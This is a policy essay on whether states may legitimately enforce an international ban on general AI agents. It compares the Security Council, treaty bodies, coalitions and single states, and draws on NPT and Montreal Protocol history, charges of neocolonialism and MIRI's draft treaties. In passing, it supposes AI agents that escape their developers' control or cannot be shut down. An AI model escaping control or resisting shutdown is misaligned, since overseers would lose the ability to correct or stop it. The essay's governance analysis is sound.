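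A treaty body is better than a coalition at giving states a say and holding them to the same rules, at least among its parties. The right to appeal is more limited than it appears. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement allows arbitration of many disputes, but not of the Board's finding that it cannot verify a state's nuclear material, which is the finding a state would most want to contest. A treaty body also has no better claim than a coalition to rule over a country that never joined.

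Whether excluded states should accept a coalition's decision depends heavily on who belongs to the coalition and what its members give up. The group behind September's call for control of frontier AI includes African and Asian countries, so it is more representative than NATO was when it intervened in Kosovo. But its members could not credibly bomb another country to stop its agents while their own ministries used American ones.

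A state acting alone meets almost none of the criteria. It could come closer to meeting them by obeying the ban itself, publishing its evidence and accepting an outside review.

### A danger to everyone

Supporters of a ban can argue that consent matters less here than in most areas of international law. A householder may not store petrol next to the neighbours' bedroom, even if he never agreed to the town's fire code. If an agent could kill people everywhere, its builder also imposes a risk on people who never accepted it. Their complaint about having no say in whether it is built is at least as good as the builder's complaint about having no say in the ban.

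I find no easy escape from this for a state that admits the danger.

But the same reasoning implies that every state has a stake in how the danger is handled. Countries with no AI industry would also suffer from a war that began with a mistaken strike, so the case for binding all states also supports hearing their views.

Many states do not agree about the danger, even though far more of them now discuss AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, notes that the UN's scientific panel warned that week that safeguards were "unravelling", but President Trump still rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

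Governments also worry about different things. The Stimson Center reported that speakers at the Council's debate in September 2025 raised disinformation, cyberattacks, online extremism and autonomous weapons. Kenya and Guyana said AI could help health systems and the response to climate change. A government that mainly fears disinformation has no obvious reason to support bombing a data centre, and one that hopes AI will improve its health system has a reason to oppose a ban on software that might help do that.

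Disagreeing with the decision does not by itself entitle a builder to go ahead. People often obey a quarantine order although they doubt that they are infected, because they trust the health authority to judge better than they can. Excluded states might similarly accept a finding about an agent from scientists they had helped to choose. They would more readily accept that a particular agent had escaped, or that its developer could not shut it down, than that a future system would destroy humanity, because investigators can check the first two claims but nobody can yet test the third. MIRI's drafts base their case for force on the third claim.

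### Does authorization change what governments and voters do?

Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, observes that since the Gulf War of 1991, states have behaved as though failing to win the Council's approval would harm them. He argues that governments and citizens want reassurance about the political consequences of an operation rather than an expert ruling on law or morality. They take the Council's approval as a sign that the major powers do not regard the operation as a transgression they must resist. If this is right, authorization of a strike on an AI project would mainly reassure other governments that the strike was unlikely to start a war between great powers, and would do little to convince them that the target was guilty.

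Thompson (2006) argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that a state seeking approval from a body whose members have varied interests informs foreign leaders and their publics about its intentions and the likely results, which affects how much support they offer. Seeking approval from an AI council made up only of the United States and its allies would send a much weaker signal.

The funding of the two wars against Iraq fits these theories. Buchanan and Keohane noted in 2004 that other countries had paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 war, which the Council authorized, while the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 war, which the Council did not authorize. But the wars also differed in other ways, since Iraq had invaded a neighbour before the 1991 war and rich Gulf states felt directly threatened.

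Governments that want to use force also try to win unanimous Council votes, even though nine would be enough, by making concessions and sometimes threats. After Yemen voted against authorizing force in November 1990, the United States cut about $70 million in aid to it. A poor country that can't afford to lose aid has less of a voice on the Council.

Evidence about voters comes mostly from the United States. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter 2004) examined how American presidents' approval ratings changed across every militarized dispute between states from 1945 to 2001. Security Council support added up to nine percentage points to the usual rise in approval. Other UN actions and support from regional security organizations had no significant effect.

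Nine points is a lot in American politics, but the figure is an upper estimate and measures the president's popularity, not support for the war. The Council may also have backed disputes in which the American case was already stronger, although the study controlled for many other factors. More basically, scholars disagree about whether such rallies are real and when they are strongest (Seo and Horiuchi 2022, *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*).

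Experiments are better at establishing cause and effect. Researchers describe the same military operation to randomly chosen groups, tell only some of them that an institution has approved it, and compare their answers. Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, combined survey data with an experiment about a hypothetical American operation and found that institutional endorsement affected support for force. People can use the endorsement as a second opinion on their leaders' judgment, as the title suggests. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz have argued from survey experiments that approval also works by creating a commitment, which people want their country to keep. If so, a widely ratified AI treaty might increase support for enforcement even without a Council vote.

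These findings only partly apply to an AI ban. Nearly all concern whether citizens support a war that their own or an allied government wants to fight. Researchers have run similar studies in Japan and Britain, but both are rich allies of the United States and neither is likely to be an excluded state. Ordinary voters also don't decide whether to join an embargo, and *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) points out that researchers have paid little attention to the people who help make foreign policy.

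*How can international organizations shape public opinion* notes that researchers have closely studied how international bodies affect support for war, but not support for environmental or human rights policy. That research may not apply to peaceful enforcement such as a chip embargo, which resembles climate policy more than war because it asks people to bear an economic cost for a shared benefit. The most useful survey would ask people in countries such as Indonesia or Nigeria whether their government should honour an embargo, and vary whether the Council, a treaty body or a coalition had ordered it.

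### What excluded states could get instead of a veto

Giving every state a veto would satisfy the demand for consent but make enforcement impossible. Elected seats on the Security Council give excluded states some influence and hinder enforcement less. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024), in *A Seat at the Table*, argue that people tend to view the UN more favourably when their country joins the Council, partly because they prefer organizations in which it has influence. But only five elected seats become free each year, for 188 countries. If they took equal turns, each would serve about once every 38 years. More than fifty have never served.

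A better model may be the fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its executive committee. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. An AI council could use a similar rule for countries with and without large AI industries. Countries without such industries could then block a decision together but not individually.

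Enforcers would give up less by explaining their decisions publicly. Buchanan and Keohane suggest adapting a procedure from domestic law, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers comments before adopting it. A treaty body could do this before changing a computing threshold. The procedure would work less well in emergencies, and publishing some technical details might help people evade the ban. Negotiating in public can also encourage governments to take extreme positions to impress an audience. Members could therefore negotiate in private but publish their reasons and as much evidence as possible when they act.

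The Council has already accepted a limited form of independent review. In 2009, a year after the European court's ruling for the Saudi businessman, it created an ombudsperson to hear petitions from people on its al-Qaida sanctions list. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions end after sixty days unless the committee agrees by consensus to keep them or a member refers the case to the full Council. Most completed petitions have succeeded. A similar office could hear petitions from companies and researchers whose assets an AI resolution had frozen, and its recommendations could also take effect by default. States would need a separate procedure because the ombudsperson cannot hear a government's complaint about an embargo or an air strike.

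Expiry dates give excluded states another chance to bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, and in return the nuclear powers accepted disarmament commitments and a stronger review process. The other members have had less leverage since, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Excluded states would do better to insist that an AI ban come up for renewal repeatedly, perhaps every five years, although each renewal would also give the leading developers a chance to let it lapse.

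## Is enforcing the ban technological neocolonialism?

Many of the states with no say in enforcement are former colonies. In the 1960s, Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, used "neocolonialism" to describe a state that is legally independent while outsiders direct its economy and, through that, its politics. In its strongest form, the charge against an AI ban is that a few rich countries built general agents, profited from them and used them to extend their lead in science and weapons. On this view, those countries now call the technology too dangerous for anyone, keep their gains and threaten to bomb countries that try to catch up.

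The charge contains four claims, and a ban could deserve some of them without deserving the rest:

- The enforcers developed the technology first and now forbid others to follow. This is true if the ban binds latecomers more tightly than leaders.
- The enforcers keep the chips and the best narrow tools. This is true if other countries still depend on them for supplies after the ban.
- The enforcers define the danger in their own terms. This is true if other countries have no part in deciding which systems are forbidden.
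- The enforcers use security to justify intervention. This is true if they may use force on their own judgment against countries that could never do the same to them.

### The colonial record

*The Evolution of International Law* (Anghie, 2006) argues that colonialism shaped the basic ideas of international law, including sovereignty. An early example is the work of Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian who lectured on Spain's claims in the Americas. Vitoria accepted that the Indians were rational and concluded that the same natural law bound them and the Spanish. In his view, that law let the Spanish travel and trade in the Indians' lands as long as they did no harm. He considered expelling them an act of war, which entitled Spain to fight back in self-defence and take territory.

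Vitoria's rule applied equally to the Spanish and the peoples of the Americas, but only the Spanish were crossing the ocean. Similarly, Article XII of MIRI's drafts lets any party attack a forbidden AI project, but few have the aircraft or malware to do so.

Nineteenth-century European lawyers openly divided states into civilized and uncivilized. John Westlake, a Cambridge professor, wrote in 1894 that the test was government, and he considered a government civilized if Europeans could live under it much as they did at home. After the First World War, the League of Nations spoke of "advanced" and "backward" territories instead, and put former German and Ottoman lands under the supervision of countries such as Britain. One British official wanted Iraq to have Arab institutions that Britain could "safely leave while pulling the strings ourselves".

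Anghie sees the same habit in the American war on terror, when the United States claimed a right to use force pre-emptively and to remake other societies for its own security. He had already compared that doctrine with colonial history in *The War on Terror and Iraq in Historical Perspective* (2005), where he also asked what it would mean for Third World states.

This record is a good reason to distrust a strong state that claims self-defence against a weak one, but it does not show that every universal rule is a pretext. Britain's ban on the slave trade was right, even though enforcing it helped Britain acquire a colony. Britain was one of the largest slave-trading nations until it banned the trade in 1807, and it then sent its navy to stop others. In 1851 its warships bombarded Lagos, partly to end the slave trade there, and ten years later it annexed the city.

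Anghie thinks poorer countries should not give up on international law, because powerful states would then shape it unopposed. After independence, these countries worked to establish rules against conquest and intervention. Those rules are now their best legal protection against a strike on a data centre.

### Complaints about AI itself

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) looks for coloniality in AI, meaning patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. One remedy it proposes is "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre of a field learn from those at its edges. For a ban, this might mean that engineers in Nairobi help define a dangerous agent. However, the paper is about how people design and use AI, not whether states may forbid it.

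Politicians now often invoke colonialism when they talk about AI, but mostly to complain about how it is spreading. The Bahamas' prime minister, Philip Davis, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "colonisation by data" was under way, according to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026). He meant that digital platforms take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their identities that were shaped elsewhere. In Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who is working with the African Union on AI strategy, warns of "colonial AI". He compares Africa's position to the colonial era, when colonial powers controlled resources, knowledge and the terms of exchange.

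These complaints could support a ban, since the most capable agents come from American and Chinese companies, and a country that stopped using them would no longer depend on those companies for agents. But it would depend on the American and Chinese governments for chips if they then decided who could buy them.

Pakistan came closer to the charge of neocolonialism. It backed calls to pace the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. That is a fair test for a ban. The best evidence on how such a deal turns out comes from nuclear weapons.

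### The nuclear bargain

The NPT openly divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That cutoff included China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, and excluded every state that tested later.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for two promises. Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline or penalty for either promise.

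The promise of technology produced useful but uneven results. The IAEA helps about 150 countries with work such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. Nuclear power went mainly to countries that were already rich or industrializing, such as Japan and West Germany. Africa's only nuclear power station is in South Africa, which opened it in 1984, seven years before joining the treaty. Argentina and Brazil also started their first power reactors before joining. Egypt, a member since 1981, is still building its first. High costs and small electricity grids explain much of this unevenness, but treaty membership was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a reactor. Suppliers also hold back uranium enrichment technology, even from members, because it can produce material for bombs.

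The disarmament promise has fared worse. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended. None of the five recognized nuclear states has given up its weapons, China is adding to its own, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The ICJ advised in 1996 that states must both negotiate on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, took Britain, India and Pakistan to the Court over this duty in 2014. The Court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any of the three had broken it.

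India never signed the NPT. After it tested weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, called the treaty "nuclear apartheid" in Foreign Affairs. The phrase accurately describes the treaty's two classes of states, but Singh was also defending India's entry into the upper one. India had first tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such sales. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, so India could buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Treaty members that had kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons for forty years could reasonably feel cheated.

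In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. More than 70 states have joined the treaty, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so it has so far served mainly as a protest against the failure of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The NPT did benefit its weaker members, who have fewer nuclear-armed neighbours as a result. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. This benefit is probably the main reason only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Governments will evidently accept an unequal rule that makes them safer. But states without nuclear weapons have waited more than fifty years for the promised disarmament, so they would be foolish to accept a similar promise about AI without deadlines.

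### Could a ban on agents be fairer?

An AI ban could apply the same rules to every state, rather than dividing states into two classes as the NPT does. If the United States and China had to shut down their own general agents, they would give up more than anyone else, at least at first. States with the most to give up have sometimes accepted such terms. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which holds all its members to the same rules, Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

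A ban that limited every country equally would still leave some countries ahead. American and Chinese companies would keep their profits, their engineers and any narrow tools that general agents had helped them build, while latecomers would lose the chance to gain the same things. This weakens the reply that the ban limits everyone equally but doesn't defeat it, because leaders that had given up their agents could no longer use them to increase their lead.

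Supporters of a ban can also point out that a disaster would not spare poor countries, which may be the least prepared for one. Xinhua reported that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a UN meeting in July 2026 that countries in the Global South generally lacked the capacity for technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting, and that the rise of agents had widened the gap. A country without that capacity has more to gain from a ban, but it also has more difficulty trusting the enforcers, because it has little ability to check their claim that a particular agent is dangerous.

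The charge of neocolonialism can also suit those who want no limits at all. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He was speaking for the country whose companies would lose the most from a ban. That interest does not make his argument wrong, but full participation in an economy that American companies dominate would not give developing countries the independence that Davis and Ndiaye want.

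The third reply is that the countries leading in AI can compensate the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most of which rich countries had produced. It banned trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, much as MIRI's drafts would deny chips to countries that don't join. China and India at first refused to join. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, and every UN member has ratified the protocol.

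The protocol also gave developing countries until 2010 to stop using the main chemicals, which rich countries had to give up by 1996. A ban on dangerous agents could not allow such a delay, because a system that might escape its owner's control is just as dangerous in a poor country. The ban would therefore have to rely more on payments to poorer countries. The amount would be harder to set than the price of a new refrigerator factory, because nobody can say how much growth a country loses by giving up agents it has not yet built.

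*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes between sharing AI to help poorer economies grow and sharing it to give countries control over their own development. It adds that leading states may also share benefits to win cooperation on rules. A hospital in Ghana might treat more patients with free use of an American diagnostic tool, but the American company could withdraw the tool during a dispute. A fund that paid Ghana to build and run its own narrow tools would give the country more control, and so would better answer the charge of neocolonialism.

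### What the drafts offer

Both of MIRI's drafts set the same training limits for every party, so the first reply holds for them on paper. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". But the drafts differ considerably in how much control they give the leaders.

| | Book draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations? | The treaty's agency; silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse |
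| Can a party buy AI chips? | Usually yes | Usually yes |
| Can a party buy machines for making chips? | Case by case, depending on the risk that it will divert them or leave | Only if the whole council agrees |
| Who pays the regular budget? | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members, at first the United States and China |

Suppose a Kenyan university wanted to train a Swahili language model with slightly more than 10^22 operations. Under the November draft, it would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. An American company would also need the Chinese inspector's permission, so the two powers would check each other. Nobody from Kenya would have such power over either country, which makes this a clear case of gatekeeping.

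The rule on chipmaking machines matters more in the long run, because a country that can buy chips but not make them still depends on those that can. The rule serves a real safety purpose, since a party might otherwise build factories, withdraw from the treaty and keep them. But it would also preserve current producers' position for as long as the treaty lasted.

The offer of chips is nonetheless a substantial benefit. The commentary on the book draft on the If Anyone Builds It site calls the ability to make and own them without interference a "positive incentive to join". It also suggests that parties could go further and refuse to rent chips to non-parties or let them use AI models over the internet. A non-party that had never tried to build a dangerous agent could then lose access to ordinary AI services as well.

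The book draft promises less sharing of other benefits than the NPT did. Its preamble refers to "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, but its articles contain no equivalent of the NPT's Article IV duty to exchange technology. Members may make voluntary contributions to help others use safe AI. When the treaty's agency tests a new model, other parties get access to it only if the owner agrees. Benefits that depend on other parties' discretion are a weak basis for asking a government to give up general agents.

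The book draft also restricts research that makes AI cheaper to train or run, including training methods suited to widely available hardware. Countries with few chips would benefit most from this research, but it would also help people train forbidden models on clusters too small for inspectors to find, so drafters could not simply exempt it. The November draft is more permissive. Its efficiency rule targets dramatic savings in computing power, and it expressly encourages research on specific uses such as medicine and climate modelling.

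Both drafts leave older models in use, so the companies that own the most capable ones could keep them to themselves. The treaty's starting date would work rather like the NPT's date of 1 January 1967. A ban on general agents would remove part of this advantage, because the owners could no longer run those models as agents either.

Scher and colleagues also allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres, but concede that different treatment could damage the agreement if others saw it as unfair. Most of the largest sensitive sites are probably in the leading countries.

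### What governments asked for in 2025 and 2026

When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said it would give every country a seat at the table for the first time. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes governments' positions on the dialogue. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, wanted it to reduce gaps in infrastructure and skills. China warned against a "club of wealthy nations". Many governments stressed their sovereignty and their right to shape the new scientific panel, while Western states tended to want independent experts on it. Only the United States opposed the effort as a whole.

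The outcome of that disagreement over the panel affects who defines the danger. Experts chosen by governments may defer to them, and experts chosen by Western institutions may share those institutions' assumptions. A panel that had members from every region and published the reasons for its findings could still be suspected of either bias, but probably less than the alternatives.

India made wider access to AI resources one of the main themes of the New Delhi summit. The series had begun in Britain in 2023 as a summit on AI safety, but the organizers renamed it to refer to AI's impact. In July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had told other leaders that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

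The dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Guterres asked for wider access to AI for the billions of people who still lack it, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said AI was too important for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Song told the meeting that open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, offers the Global South a way to adopt AI that suits local needs. A strict ban on agents would put that option at risk, because open models are easy to turn into agents.

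In September, AI came up in more General Assembly speeches than climate change or human rights did. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, concluded that AI governance must attend to developing countries and prevent a new divide (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly concludes general debate*, 2026). IANS reported that Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, and that the Maldives asked for a say in making the rules. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, the request most compatible with a binding ban.

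These governments mostly want more AI and more say over it. A ban on general agents would leave them with less of at least one kind of AI, so its supporters would need to offer a great deal of the other kinds. Narrow tools for health care, education and public services would meet many of the needs the Maldives described, but they would do less for a government that hopes to build its own AI industry.

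### How exposed is each route?

| | Leaders forbid others to follow | Leaders keep chips and tools | Leaders define the danger | Security excuses intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | High, because of the veto | Medium | High | Medium |
| Treaty body | Low, if limits are equal | Medium | Low, if all parties choose the board and experts | Low |
| Coalition | High, unless members ban their own agents | High | High | High |
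| Single state | High, unless it bans its own agents | High, if it makes chips | Very high | Very high |

If the Security Council enforced an AI ban, its five permanent members, which all have nuclear weapons and a veto, would be protected from enforcement themselves. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. Because the Council needs nine votes to act, it is less likely than a single state to use security as an excuse, although the intervention in Libya showed how far states can stretch a Council mandate. The Council also has no fund for sharing technology, so it would have to rely on promises of sharing made outside the Council.

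A treaty body is the least open to the charge of neocolonialism, but only if its members design it well. The third claim would apply to the body in the November draft, because the United States and China could each veto its technical decisions. The fourth claim would apply under either draft, because Article XII would let single states use force. Even a fair treaty body would leave its poorer members dependent on others for chips, unless the treaty required producers to supply them.

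A coalition whose members control the supply of chips and chip-making machines can enforce a ban easily, but that control is also what most exposes it to the charge of neocolonialism. China has made this complaint about American export controls for years. The group behind September's call for control of frontier AI includes Kenya and South Africa, but including them helps only if they can influence the decision to cut off a country. A coalition could answer the first claim by shutting down its own members' agents before anyone else's, without waiting for a treaty.

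A state enforcing the ban alone would have the weakest answer to the charge of neocolonialism. If the United States did it, the country with the most capable AI companies would be deciding alone that another country's project was too dangerous to exist. Shutting down its own agents first would remove the charge of hypocrisy, but the target country would still have to take its word about the danger.

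Drafters could make any legal route less open to the charge of neocolonialism by tying enforcement powers to whether the enforcers have met their own obligations. The NPT lets a nuclear state demand inspections in other countries while its own disarmament talks make no progress. An AI treaty could instead set dates by which the leading AI states must shut down their agents and pay into a fund for narrow tools, and suspend a party's right to vote for sanctions if it missed them. The United States and China would dislike this condition, but it would not restrict them if they met the deadlines.
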